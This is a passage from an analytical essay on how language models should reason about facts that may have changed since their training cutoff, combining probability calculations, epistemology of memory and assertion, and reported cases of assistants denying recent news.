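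Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, adds that small or obscure changes escape coverage even on important subjects. Scientists could revise their estimate of how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from a range of 2.5 to 4 degrees to one of 2.45 to 3.98, and most people would never hear of it. Levy also notes that people can believe they are covered when they aren't, and nothing in their own experience would reveal the mistake. These problems are especially serious for a model, which learns about thousands of subjects from one corpus. It needs to estimate coverage separately for a change of president, a change of headteacher and a change of dose.

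### Silence before and after a cutoff

Let c be the probability that, if a change had happened, a report of it would have reached the model. The probability of seeing no report is 1 − c if there was a change and 1 if there wasn't, so by Bayes' rule, seeing no report multiplies the odds that nothing has changed by 1/(1 − c). That factor is 10 when c is 0.9, but only about 1.4 when c is 0.3. This calculation ignores false reports of a change, such as the obituary of the elder George Bush that *Der Spiegel* published online by mistake in 2012, which Pedersen and Kallestrup mention.

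For a model, c depends on when the change happened. It may be high for a change years before the cutoff, but it is lower for the last months before the cutoff, which are thinly covered. For any change after the cutoff, c is zero and the odds are multiplied by 1, so the absence of a report is no evidence that nothing has changed. In Goldberg's terms, the newspapers are still reporting, but the model would no longer come across their reports.

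Hossain and colleagues found that a model can have learned a newer name and still answer with the old one. A model's failure to name a successor is therefore weaker evidence that there is none than the absence of the successor's name from the corpus, and c has to allow for failures of recall as well as gaps in the text.

### A worked example

A page from January 2021 names Joan Pratt as head of Eastmere's school. Heads there have no fixed terms, leave at a rate of 0.2 a year, and don't return. A model's training data ends in January 2023 and contains nothing about a successor. If Pratt had left before the cutoff, the model would have learned of it with probability 0.9. A user asks in January 2024 who the head is.

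By persistence alone, the gap is three years and the chance that Pratt is still head is exp(−0.6), or 0.55.

Silence improves this estimate, but only for the two years up to the cutoff. Before taking silence into account, the chance that Pratt was still head in January 2023 is exp(−0.4), or 0.67, and the chance that she had left is 0.33. If she had left, there is a 0.1 chance that the model would have picked up nothing. So

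P(still head at the cutoff | silence) = 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95

The third year has no coverage, so the probability falls at the ordinary rate:

0.95 × exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.78

Other values of c give different results:

| Chance of noticing a change before the cutoff | Still head at the cutoff | Still head a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
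| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Even perfect coverage up to the cutoff can't raise the later figure above 0.82.

Thin coverage near the cutoff lowers the estimate. Suppose the model would have learned of a departure in the last six months before the cutoff with a probability of only 0.3, and of an earlier one with a probability of 0.9, as before. The probability that the report is still true is then 0.90 at the cutoff and 0.74 a year later. Those six months are a quarter of the time between the page and the cutoff, but they account for about two-thirds of the probability that the report is already false at the cutoff.

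A model that takes the cutoff for the present keeps the figure of 0.95. It expects to be wrong about 5% of such facts and is actually wrong about 22% of them. Giving it the right date may hardly help. If it correctly puts the page three years in the past but treats all three years as covered, it calculates

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92

To reach 0.78, it has to use both today's date and the date when its information stopped.

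### When the gap is unknown

Often a model has no date in its input, so it can't calculate the gap between its cutoff and its use. Dean and Kanazawa's method for an uncertain starting time also works here. It weights the survival probability for each possible time by how likely that time is, then adds up the results. Suppose that, as in the earlier estimate for a typical release, the gap is equally likely to be anything from 9 to 27 months. The chance that Pratt is still head is 0.82 at the short end, 0.61 at the long end and 0.71 on average. Using only the middle value, 18 months, also gives 0.71. For a fact that changes this slowly, a rough guess at the gap is nearly as good as a careful one, but setting the gap to zero is a serious mistake.

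A model that places its cutoff too early can be too cautious. If the model in the example placed its cutoff at January 2022, it would count silence as evidence for only one year and treat the next two as uncovered. Its estimate for January 2024 would be 0.66 instead of 0.78. Models often give cutoffs that are too early, so some may discount good information this way.

The date of writing may be missing too. If the page about Pratt came from January 2013 instead of 2021, and the corpus still didn't mention a successor, the probability that the page is still true would be 0.61 at the cutoff and 0.50 a year later. If the page were equally likely to come from any time in the ten years before the cutoff, the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.72. When coverage is good, the date of writing still matters, but less, because any successor would probably have appeared in the corpus.

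### Assistants that denied recent events

In 2025, 22 public broadcasters tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. According to the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them, with outdated information among the most common faults. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The German broadcaster DW reported that an assistant named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office.

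Not all of these errors come from assuming that old facts still hold regardless of how much time has passed, although they look as if they do. Copilot called Francis the current pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death. A better estimate of the rate of change would not have fixed this error, because Copilot already had the information and failed to apply it.

The study also found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The trade war and the death toll changed quickly, but questions about them also required more detail and judgement than the World Cup question, so the contrast is only weak evidence that rapid change causes errors.

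An assistant can even deny an event that a user tells it about. On 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several assistants why it had happened. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, quotes ChatGPT's explanation that confusion can come from sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also denied the capture and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

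The model behind that version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Silence about the capture of a president would soon have been strong evidence to someone following the news that it hadn't happened, but it was no evidence to a model with no text from the previous 16 months. The model did have reason to think the event unlikely, since such captures are rare, just as Victoria has reason to think a Canadian declaration of war unlikely before she considers the news. But a rare event can still happen after the cutoff, and a user who asks why it happened has supplied some evidence that it did. If presidents like Maduro leave office at a rate of 0.1 a year, there was already about a 1 in 8 chance that he had left for some reason. The model therefore needed to check whether he was still in power even before the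 question mentioned his capture.

*Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) treats appeals to coverage as a way of closing an argument, because they let a hearer dismiss a surprising claim with little discussion. That saves time when the coverage is real, but in ChatGPT's case it ended discussion of the question that most needed a search.

Claude also started without information about the capture. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude first replied that the capture "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025", then searched the web and gave a correct summary. Its first reply covered only the period up to its cutoff, leaving open the possibility that the capture had happened since.

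CJR's researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, blame ChatGPT's answer on the software that decides when to search, not on the cutoff. When they asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly, and its developer is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. Both explanations can be right, since the model lacked the news because of its cutoff and the assistant then failed to search for it. Neither excuses a flat denial, because even without searching, an assistant can allow for the 16 months missing from its training data.

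In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (2026), Brian Earp describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 on 6 January 2026 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize. It replied that she hadn't, and that people were confusing the Nobel with the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize. When he pasted in a sentence from the *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel, it called the sentence factually wrong and said the newspaper should correct it.

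The Nobel committee normally announces a peace prize every October, so this was a scheduled change, which a constant rate predicts poorly. A model whose information ends before an October announcement can name earlier winners with fair confidence, because Nobel prizes are very well covered. By the following January, its answers should reflect that there is probably a new winner missing from its information. Machado's earlier Sakharov Prize was no reason to rule her out.

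## Whether passing time removes justification

Suppose that in June 2021 a woman read in a careful newspaper that Paul Odell was mayor of Eastmere, then moved abroad and heard nothing more about the town. Her belief was justified at the time. At the rate of change assumed earlier for a local office, 0.2 a year, the chance that he is still mayor in June 2026 is about 37%. That doesn't settle whether she is still justified in believing it, because philosophers disagree about what justification depends on. Some think it depends on the evidence she has now, some on how she acquired the belief, and others on how often beliefs of that kind are true.

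An argument that the old report no longer justifies a belief about the present, applied to a language model, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A report supports a claim about the time when someone made it.
2. A present-tense belief is about the time when someone holds it.
3. Moving from one to the other requires justification for thinking that nothing relevant has changed.
4. A model usually lacks this justification, because it can't tell how old the report is or how much time has passed.
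5. So the report alone doesn't justify the present-tense belief.

Most objections are to the third premise, but the first two determine what a believer would be keeping if she kept her belief.

### What the report supports

Read strictly, the first premise is too narrow. A report that a school has appointed a new head is good evidence about next week as well as today. If evidence supported claims only about the moment it came from, sight would not support claims about the present either, because light takes time to arrive. McGinn points out in *Knowledge, Memory, and Time* that light from a distant galaxy may preserve information for many years, and that the galaxy may be gone by the time anyone sees it. A better premise is that a report directly supports a claim about its own time, and supports claims about later times only with an assumption about how long such facts last.

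A reader who trusts the reporter completely still needs that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* gives the example of Andy, who tells Mike, "My pants are on fire." If Mike believes him, he should conclude that the pants of the man speaking to him are on fire, not that his own are. Philosophers call this adjustment recentering. A reader in 2026 has to make a similar adjustment for time and conclude that Odell was mayor on the day the reporter wrote.

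Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, distinguishes theories on which a hearer's evidence is only that the speaker said something from "transmission" theories, on which the fact itself becomes the hearer's evidence. Even on the more generous transmission theories, the fact a reader could learn from a 2021 article is about 2021.

The second premise holds whichever of two theories of tensed belief is correct. David Lewis holds that what a person believes can be true at one time and false at another. John Perry holds that a belief's content includes a time and never changes its truth value, and he separates this content from the belief's role in guiding action. On either theory, someone who thinks in 2026 that Odell is mayor is right only if he is mayor in 2026.

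The theories differ over what it takes to keep a belief. Bradley (2013), in *Dynamic Beliefs and the Passage of Time*, sides with Perry. He argues that a person who thinks "today is Monday" and, a day later, "yesterday was Monday" hasn't changed her mind, although Lewis's theory implies that she has replaced one belief with another. Bradley calls this adjustment "mutation" and distinguishes it from learning something new. If he is right, a woman who has kept her belief from 2021 now believes that Odell was mayor in 2021. If she still thinks "Odell is mayor", she has acquired a different belief, even though the words are the same.

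### A belief whose source is forgotten

Memory provides the best examples of justification that outlasts its evidence. In a case from Alvin Goldman, Sally read last year in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. She still believes it, but she has forgotten where she learned it and has found no other evidence. Goldman argues that her belief is still justified because she acquired it properly. In a second version, she read it in the *National Enquirer*, a sensational tabloid. She has the same general confidence in her memory as in the first version, but Goldman holds that her belief is unjustified because its source was bad.

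His verdict on the first Sally fits preservationism. On this view, if a person forms a justified belief that *p* and keeps that belief in memory, it is still prima facie justified later, meaning it is justified unless the person has a defeater. In *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, Frise (2017) describes the view as an unchallenged orthodoxy and argues against it.

This definition doesn't mention tense, so whether it covers the belief about Odell depends on what *p* stands for. If Bradley is right, *p* includes a time. Preservationism then preserves justification for the belief that Odell was mayor in 2021 and implies nothing about 2026. If *p* can be a tensed claim, preservationism has an awkward result. Suppose a man justifiably thinks at noon that his train leaves in ten minutes, and at one o'clock he still thinks it leaves in ten minutes. He would have prima facie justification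 for expecting a train at ten past one. A preservationist could reply that a look at the clock defeats this justification, but the one o'clock belief seems to have had no justification to defeat.

The broccoli example doesn't show this problem because the health effects of broccoli don't change from year to year. Suppose Sally had read instead that broccoli cost two dollars a pound at her local market. A year later, she has forgotten the source but still believes that broccoli costs two dollars a pound there. The newspaper's reliability is a good reason to think it got last year's price right, but little reason to think the price hasn't changed since.

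A model that gives Odell's name without any record of its source resembles Sally, but preservationism may not extend to it. Weatherson thinks memory can keep a fact as evidence. He remembers that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, though he didn't watch it and has forgotten how he found out. But he rejects the matching view of testimony and holds that memory preserves only what the person once knew. If a model has only learned to predict other people's sentences about Eastmere, it may never have known anything about the town for its weights to preserve. Weatherson's example is also a claim about a particular year, which the passage of time can't make false.

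### Keeping a belief until contrary evidence arrives

According to epistemic conservatives, as Frise describes their view, believing something is enough to give a person prima facie justification for continuing to believe it, even without a good source. On this view, the third premise is too strong. The woman abroad doesn't need a reason to think that Odell is still mayor, as long as she has no reason to think he isn't.

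This policy is sensible for someone who would hear about a change. But the woman abroad has no coverage of Eastmere, and a model has no coverage of events after its cutoff, so hearing nothing gives neither of them a reason to think nothing has changed. Much of the appeal of conservatism about tensed beliefs seems to depend on good coverage.

Conservatives are right that the demand for justification has to stop somewhere. The woman's best reason for thinking Odell may still be in office is what she knows about how long mayors serve, but that information is old too, and the council might have changed the length of the term. If she needed new evidence for every such assumption, she could never justify any belief about the present. The third premise is therefore reasonable only if a general expectation about how long facts of a certain kind last can count as justification without being rechecked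 each time.

*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) defends a different kind of conservatism and argues against the doctrine that a rational person's beliefs always match their present evidence. Schwarz first considers someone who learns from a renowned biologist that frogs have three livers, then forgets the conversation but keeps the belief. The belief may be evidence for itself, so this isn't a clear case of lost evidence. If you usually have good reasons for your beliefs about anatomy, finding that you have this one suggests that you once had a good reason for it.

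In Schwarz's main example, you build an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat and activate it on Friday. It has the same experiences and apparent memories as you, so on Friday your evidence arguably doesn't show which of the two you are. Schwarz thinks you should still be confident that you are the ordinary person, as you were on Monday, because you have learned nothing since then that you would have counted on Monday as evidence against it.

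One of his arguments uses a bet in a version of the case where you duplicate your whole body and its surroundings. On Monday, you pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if you ever went to school. By Saturday, you think there is an even chance that you are the duplicate, who never went to school, so you sell the ticket for 60 cents. You have lost 30 cents through a change of mind that you could have predicted.

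This rests on the principle that information you already regarded as irrelevant to a claim shouldn't change your confidence in it. Schwarz applies the principle only to claims whose truth value is certain not to change, such as an adult's claim "I once went to school." It doesn't cover "Odell is mayor," whose truth value could change.

The woman's beliefs show why the restriction matters. Suppose that in 2021 she is 95% confident in the article, expects no further news from Eastmere, and knows roughly how long mayors serve. If we ignore the small chance that Odell could return to office, her confidence should be:

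| Claim | In June 2021 | In June 2026, with no news |
|---|---|---|
| Odell is mayor in June 2021 | 95% | 95% |
| Odell is mayor in June 2026 | 35% | 35% |
| Odell is mayor now | 95% | 35% |

The 35% is 95% of 37%. Her confidence in the two dated claims stays the same, as Schwarz's principle requires. Her confidence in the last claim falls because "now" has moved from June 2021 to June 2026. So she hasn't lost any justification for a dated claim. In 2026, the present-tense belief is about whether Odell is mayor in 2026, and she never had much justification for believing that he would be.

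Some philosophers think the passage of time can change confidence even in dated claims. In Frank Arntzenius's Prisoner example, a man without a clock knows that the light in his cell will go off at midnight only if a coin landed a certain way. As the evening passes and the light stays on, he becomes more confident that midnight has passed, so he should apparently become more confident that the coin landed the other way. Bradley argues that such cases don't show this. Even if they do, they depend on being unsure of the time while waiting for a signal, whereas the woman has a calendar and isn't waiting for a signal.

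### The same model two years later

Time-slice theorists hold that only a person's present mental state matters to what they can rationally believe. Evidentialists who count only present evidence reach similar conclusions. Both can still say that Sally's belief is justified, because she seems to remember that broccoli is healthy. Frise (2023) reports in *Epistemological Problems of Memory* that some philosophers think seeming to remember something is itself prima facie justification for believing it. But the Sally who read the tabloid seems to remember it too, so time-slice theorists and these evidentialists have to accept that her belief is justified in both cases or find some other present difference between the cases.

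Schwarz objects that time-slice views can't explain even simple cases. Suppose you see someone put two apples in an empty box and take one out. You should believe that one is left, but this assumes that you should have kept the information that two went in. The objection is persuasive, but it doesn't show that old reports justify beliefs about the present. A month later, you should still believe that the box contained one apple when you left, but whether it contains one now depends on whether anyone has added or removed apples since.

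Time-slice views oddly imply that a language model's answer to a question can be as justified 18 months after the model's release as in the month of release. These views hold that only the model's present state matters, and without a date in its input, the model is in the same state both times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives a human example. Internalism holds that people with identical mental lives have the same justification, which implies that your belief that there are boxes in the basement stays justified even if your neighbour has stolen them all.

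Externalists deny that justification depends only on what is in the mind. Process reliabilists, for example, ask whether the process that produces or maintains a belief tends to produce true beliefs. In the earlier example, the chance that Joan Pratt was still headteacher fell from 0.82 to 0.61 while the model was in use. A time-slice theorist could say that the undated model's belief had the same support throughout, perhaps based on the average chance. A reliabilist would say that its support fell from month to month, though nothing in the model had changed.

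Reliabilists also reject the third premise as stated. They hold that a believer doesn't need justification for thinking that nothing has changed, as long as relying on old reports is in fact reliable for facts of that kind. Frise notes that they usually regard memory as conditionally reliable, meaning that it typically produces true beliefs if the beliefs it stored were true. Memory can meet this standard for dated claims over any length of time. For tensed claims that it stores unchanged, whether it does depends on how quickly the facts change and how much time has passed.

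The answer also depends on how broadly we describe the process. Suppose a model answers 80 questions about capital cities and 20 about mayors by repeating accurate reports that are five years old. At the rates assumed earlier, about 99.5% of its answers about capitals and 37% of those about mayors will still be true, or 87% overall. "Repeating five-year-old reports" is a fairly reliable process, but "repeating five-year-old reports about mayors" isn't. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. The narrower description seems better here, because the two rates are very different and questions about capitals are easy to tell from questions about mayors. A reliabilist who uses the narrower description will accept the argument's conclusion for mayors and reject it for capitals.

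### What the defeater would be

Passing time can count against a belief even if the believer doesn't know that the time has passed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes mental-state defeaters, which are part of the believer's own experience or beliefs, from propositional defeaters, which are true claims that would remove the belief's justification if the believer learned them. Until then, a propositional defeater prevents the belief from being knowledge but leaves it justified. When Rip van Winkle wakes up, the fact that he has slept for twenty years is a propositional defeater for his beliefs about who governs the country. Once somebody tells him, he has a mental-state defeater as well.

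A belief someone already holds can also become a defeater when they learn something new. The woman abroad knows in 2026 that five years have passed. If she thinks mayors of Eastmere serve for life, this gives her little reason to doubt that Odell is still in office. If she then learns that the town holds an election every four years, the five years become a strong reason for doubt.

There are three different facts about time that might defeat a belief based on an old report:

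- **Some time has passed.** This is true of every report and every memory. If it were enough to remove justification, hardly anyone would have a justified belief about the present.
- **Much time has passed for this kind of fact.** This is a genuine defeater, and its effect varies. Once Odell is more likely than not to have left office, the woman has some reason to believe that he isn't mayor, though he may still be likelier than any other single candidate. An old report that Eastmere's bridge is open loses its value without giving any reason to think that the bridge is closed, since it reopens after each closure.
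- **The believer doesn't know how much time has passed.** This matters if some of the possible gaps are long enough for the fact to have changed. Someone who can't tell whether a report is one year old or three can still rely on it for the capital of France.

Losing a report's date can also make other defeaters harder to apply. Frise describes Brown, who learned something from a history textbook and forgot where she read it. She then discovers that the textbook is mostly false. It isn't obvious whether this discovery defeats her belief, since she can't connect the two. Similarly, suppose a user tells a model that everything printed about Eastmere before 2022 is out of date. If the model has lost the date of the article about Odell, it can't determine whether the warning applies to his name.

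### A traveller, a clock and a note

A man returns from a year without news at a remote research station, knowing how long he has been away. He can keep his beliefs about capital cities, should be less sure of his beliefs about government ministers, and should give up his beliefs about share prices. The same year has passed for all three, so time passing can't by itself remove justification.

If he didn't know how long he had been away, his sense of time might not help. In *Belief update*, Schwarz imagines a patient about to enter a medically induced coma. She is 90% confident that the doctors will wake her after a week and 10% confident that they will wake her after a day. She also knows that, either way, she will wake up feeling that only a day or two has passed. Schwarz argues that she should ignore this feeling and remain 90% confident that it has been a week.

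Alternatively, she could move her earlier beliefs forward by however long the coma seems to have lasted. Suppose her feeling gives a probability of 90% to one day and 1% to a week. After she rules out the days on which she would still be unconscious, the weights are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for one day and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for a week. She would become about 91% confident that she had slept for only a day, because of a feeling she knew she would have however long she slept. Similarly, given the same input, a model has the same tendency to write as if it were still its cutoff year no matter when training ended, so the tendency is not evidence of how long ago that was.

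The second case is standard in discussions of knowledge. A man looks at a clock that reads three o'clock and believes it is three. He is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Most philosophers would say his belief is justified, since he has no reason to doubt the clock, but he doesn't know the time. A model that names Odell while he happens to be mayor is in a similar position, because it would have given the same name even if he had lost the election.

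However, a stopped display can still be useful. A clock face that shows hours and minutes is right for only two minutes a day after it stops, but a display that shows only the year and stops in January is right until the end of December. Someone who knew that the year display had stopped a few weeks ago could usually still rely on it. Similarly, an old report of which city is a country's capital is usually still reliable, while an old share price usually isn't.

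The third case is an undated note on a shop door that reads "Back in ten minutes". A customer can't tell when the ten minutes began. Schwarz describes the same difficulty with places. If an expert believes that it is raining, and you have no idea where the expert is, you can't tell whether it is raining where you are. But if the customer knows that the shopkeeper always keeps her word and takes the note down when she returns, the customer can tell that the note is less than ten minutes old. A customer who is equally likely to arrive at any moment in that time will wait five minutes on average.

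Now suppose somebody photographs the door and archives the picture. The note will remain in the photograph even after the shopkeeper returns, so its presence there no longer shows that the shopkeeper is still out. Similarly, the presence of a council's web page in a training corpus doesn't show that the information on it is still current.

### A model that knows only today's date

The fourth premise is about a model that can't determine how old its sources are. Suppose a system prompt correctly gives the current date as June 2026 and the end of the training data as June 2023, but the model has no dates for the texts it learned from. Those texts must be at least three years old, and a rough limit like this is often enough, so the missing dates matter less than the premise suggests.

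For Odell, the model needs only a lower limit on the source's age. Even if it could be certain that he was mayor at the cutoff, the chance that he still is would fall to 55% after three more years. An older source could only lower that chance, so the model has a defeater for an unqualified belief that he is mayor, whatever the date of the article. An upper limit is enough for a capital city, because if the source is at most 30 years old, the chance that it is still right is at least 97% at the rate assumed earlier.

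The missing date matters most for facts that change at a moderate rate. Suppose recommendations in drug guidelines change at the earlier rate of 0.1 a year, and the model's source is between 3 and 13 years old. If we leave aside what the model might infer from not having seen a newer guideline, the chance that the recommendation still stands is 74% if the source is 3 years old and 27% if it is 13. The model would be fairly confident in the recommendation if it knew the source was 3 years old, but should doubt it if it knew the source was 13 years old. So models often lack the dates of their sources, as the fourth premise states, but this removes the justification for only some of their beliefs.

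### Disagreements about tense and about justification

Replacing each tensed claim with a dated one is one way to tell which of these disagreements are about tense. If the belief is that Odell was mayor in June 2021, nobody needs to assume that nothing has changed since, so the third premise is unnecessary. Preservationists and their opponents can still disagree about whether memory keeps the belief justified, but no longer about whether a later election matters. Writing "Back at 3.10 p.m. on 4 May" would also fix the problem with the shopkeeper's note.

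Adding a date doesn't settle the case of the two Sallys. "Broccoli was good for people last year" is a dated claim, but philosophers would still disagree about whether a forgotten tabloid can justify it. Brown's textbook and Schwarz's brain in a vat also raise questions about justification that dates can't answer. A date would help with the stopped clock by telling the man when it stopped, but he could still form a true belief by luck in many other ways.

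Suppose the same model gives the same answer at two different times. If the answer is a dated claim, the reliabilist has no reason to lower its support as the months pass, so the reliabilist and the time-slice theorist can both treat the two uses alike. They still disagree about whether anything outside the model can affect its justification, including, for tensed claims, the date on which somebody uses it.

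## What a model may assert, and in what form

The woman who moved abroad does no harm if she still privately thinks of Paul Odell as mayor of Eastmere, but she should be more careful if a friend asks her whom to name in a court document. People can also properly say things they don't believe. Jennifer Lackey's example is a teacher who is a creationist for religious reasons but tells her class that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Rules for assertion therefore don't simply follow from rules for belief, and they may apply to a language model's answers whether or not the model believes anything.

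### Three rules applied to the mayor

Timothy Williamson's rule is that you should assert something only if you know it. One of his arguments is about lotteries. Before the organisers announce the result, it seems wrong to tell someone flatly "Your ticket didn't win", even if the ticket had one chance in a million. Williamson thinks this is because the speaker doesn't know that it lost. Lackey's rule is weaker. You should assert only what it is reasonable for you to believe, and you should assert it at least partly for that reason. Other philosophers let the standard vary with the stakes. Keith DeRose agrees that assertion requires knowledge, but holds that how much evidence a person needs to count as knowing depends on the context, which can include how serious a mistake would be.

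Suppose someone in June 2026 has only the 2021 article and says "Paul Odell is the mayor of Eastmere." At the rate of change assumed earlier, the chance that he is still in office is about 37%, so the claim breaks all three rules. It breaks Williamson's rule even if Odell is still mayor, because the speaker is then right by luck, like the man with the stopped clock.

The rules give different results when the report is newer. If a careful newspaper named Odell as mayor a month ago, the chance that he has left since is under 2%, so Lackey's rule allows the plain claim that he is mayor. If Odell resigned yesterday, a speaker who makes that claim without having heard the news still follows Lackey's rule but breaks Williamson's, though with a good excuse. On a view where the standard for assertion varies with the stakes, the month-old report may be enough for addressing a thank-you letter but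 not for a solicitor who needs the mayor's signature on a land sale.

A developer can plan for Lackey's rule more easily than for Williamson's. Nobody can tell in advance which mayors will resign, but a developer can estimate how long mayors usually serve and how long people will use the model, and use those estimates to decide how the model should answer.

### If models don't assert anything

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* argues that present-day language models can't make assertions. It holds that to assert something in the full sense, a speaker must be able to cooperate with the hearer, which means being disposed to give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation. It argues that models lack this disposition.

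The rules are still useful, because the same paper allows that models might pass on knowledge as a reliable clock does. We can ask whether a clock is accurate enough to rely on without thinking that it asserts the time, and we can blame its maker if it isn't accurate enough. Developers choose the instructions and training examples that shape a model's wording, so we can hold them to a rule about that wording. A suitable rule is that a model shouldn't produce a plain present-tense sentence for a user who will take it as an assertion, unless a person with the same evidence could properly assert it.

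### Four ways to answer

A model that has learned about Odell from the 2021 article could answer a question about the mayor in several forms.

| Answer | What it commits the speaker to | Evidence it needs | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paul Odell is the mayor." | He holds the office today. | A recent report, or an old one if the office rarely changes hands | Nothing if it is right, but no warning if it is wrong |
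| "Paul Odell was the mayor in 2021." | He held the office then. | A reliable report and its date | The user has to judge whether it is still true. |
| "Paul Odell may still be the mayor." | There is a real chance that he holds the office today. | A rough idea of the age of the report and the rate of change | The user has to decide whether to check, with no date to go on. |
| "The council's website lists Paul Odell as mayor." (after a search) | The page names him and is current enough to rely on. | A relevant page and some sign of its age | A wait, and a wrong answer if the page is old |

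Hedged answers can also be wrong. "Odell is probably still the mayor" is wrong unless the chance that Odell is still in office is above one half. At the assumed rate, that chance falls below one half about three and a half years after a report on a local officeholder. The 2021 article is five years old in 2026, so it supports saying that Odell may still be the mayor, but not that Odell probably is.

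A hedge can mark a claim as a guess, or it can replace the claim with one about probability. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, compares asserting something with speculating that it is so. Both present the same claim as true and are mistaken if it is false, but a person who asserts it also represents themselves as having good enough grounds. "My guess is Odell" is a speculation in this sense, and it is wrong if somebody else is mayor. "There is a 37% chance that it's Odell" is a claim about probability, and it can be correct even if he lost the election.

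Goldberg argues that the further a statement falls short of an assertion, the more the hearer has to do to gain knowledge from it. In his main example, the hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker's speculations because he knows her well. Her standards are so high that her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions, and he has kept a record of them. A user could similarly rely on a model's hedged answers after learning how often they turn out to be right. But if a model adds "this may have changed" to every answer, the user gets the same warning about the capital of France as about the mayor of Eastmere, and will soon stop reading it.

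### When the date in a dated answer is wrong

A dated answer seems the safest of the four, but its date has to be right. Suppose the Eastmere model answers "As of 2023, the mayor is Paul Odell", taking the year from its reported cutoff. If Odell resigned in 2022, that answer is false, though "Odell was the mayor in 2021" is still true. If the model has no information from after the 2021 article, the chance that he was still mayor in 2023 is only about 67%. Naming Helen Marsh "as of 2023" would certainly be false, because Odell had replaced her by 2021.

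The wrong date also misleads a user who allows for the time that has passed. Counting from 2023, the user would put Odell's chance of still being mayor in 2026 at 55% instead of 37%.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may end at January 2025. If local government is one of those domains, an answer beginning "As of March 2026" could rest on information from 14 months earlier. If that answer names a local officeholder, there is about a one in five chance that it was already false in March 2026. Models' self-reported cutoffs are often too early, so a model that attaches one to its answer may make the opposite mistake and date newer information too far back.

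A model often doesn't know when its source was written, but it can avoid claiming more than it knows by giving its training cutoff as the latest possible date. If a user asks in 2026 who the mayor is, a model with a 2023 cutoff can say, "My information on this is from 2023 or earlier, and it names Paul Odell." This is true whether the model learned the name from a page written in 2021 or in 2023. The user learns only the minimum age of the information, but for a mayor that is enough to show that the answer needs checking.

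### A workplace limit given without warning

*LLMLagBench* opens with a case in which a model did not warn that its information might be old, an omission that could have affected someone's health. The researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model based its answer on US workplace standards that the researchers describe as outdated, and which allow more lead than the limit of 15 micrograms in European Union rules from February 2024.

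The researchers put the model's knowledge cutoff at about October 2023, so it could not have learned of the new limit from its training text. Its mistake was to give the older thresholds without a date. If it had added "Under the US rules I know of, from 2023 or earlier", a safety officer in Poland would have known that the answer was about another country and might be old. The place matters as much as the date, because a European limit doesn't replace an American standard for a factory in Ohio. The case is therefore a clearer example of a missing warning than of one rule replacing another.

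This case is also harder to notice than a question about who is mayor. The model's advice assumed a limit that the user hadn't asked about, and nothing in the question's wording pointed to a rule that might have changed. An instruction to add a date to answers about current events would probably not cover it.

### The dates that developers publish

Users don't all get the same information about how old a model's knowledge is. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation page for a model released in September 2026, gives June 2026 as both the reliable knowledge cutoff and the end of the training data. The page also lists reliable cutoffs for three other models on sale at the time. The earliest is February 2025, for Claude Haiku 4.5, so two customers could have received answers on the same day from models whose reliable cutoffs were 16 months apart. Anthropic's public help page gives only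 the end of the training data for each model. For Haiku 4.5 this is July 2025, so a user who reads that page will expect more recent knowledge than a developer who reads the technical documentation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single knowledge cutoff, 30 April 2026. Users can't tell from this date how reliable the model is on events from the preceding winter, even though a date precise to the day looks more informative than a month. Google's note about Gemini 3.8 Flash is less precise but more useful because it states that the cutoff varies by subject, though it would be more useful if it named the subjects.

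A developer could help most by publishing reliable cutoff dates for a few broad kinds of fact, such as national politics, local government, medical guidance and software. A model could then attach the relevant date to each claim instead of using one date for everything.

### What models are told to say about dates

Anthropic's published instructions for one of its models, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), give the model's reliable cutoff as the end of June 2026 and include a space for the current date. The model should answer as a very well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from the present. If a user asks about a current officeholder, it should give its latest information, say that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. If a user mentions an event from after June 2026, it should neither confirm nor deny the event without searching.

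Under these instructions, a model asked to name a city's mayor would give a hedged answer and suggest looking it up. The instructions would also rule out a reply like "That didn't happen", which ChatGPT gave about the capture of Nicolás Maduro. They don't show how reliably the model follows them.

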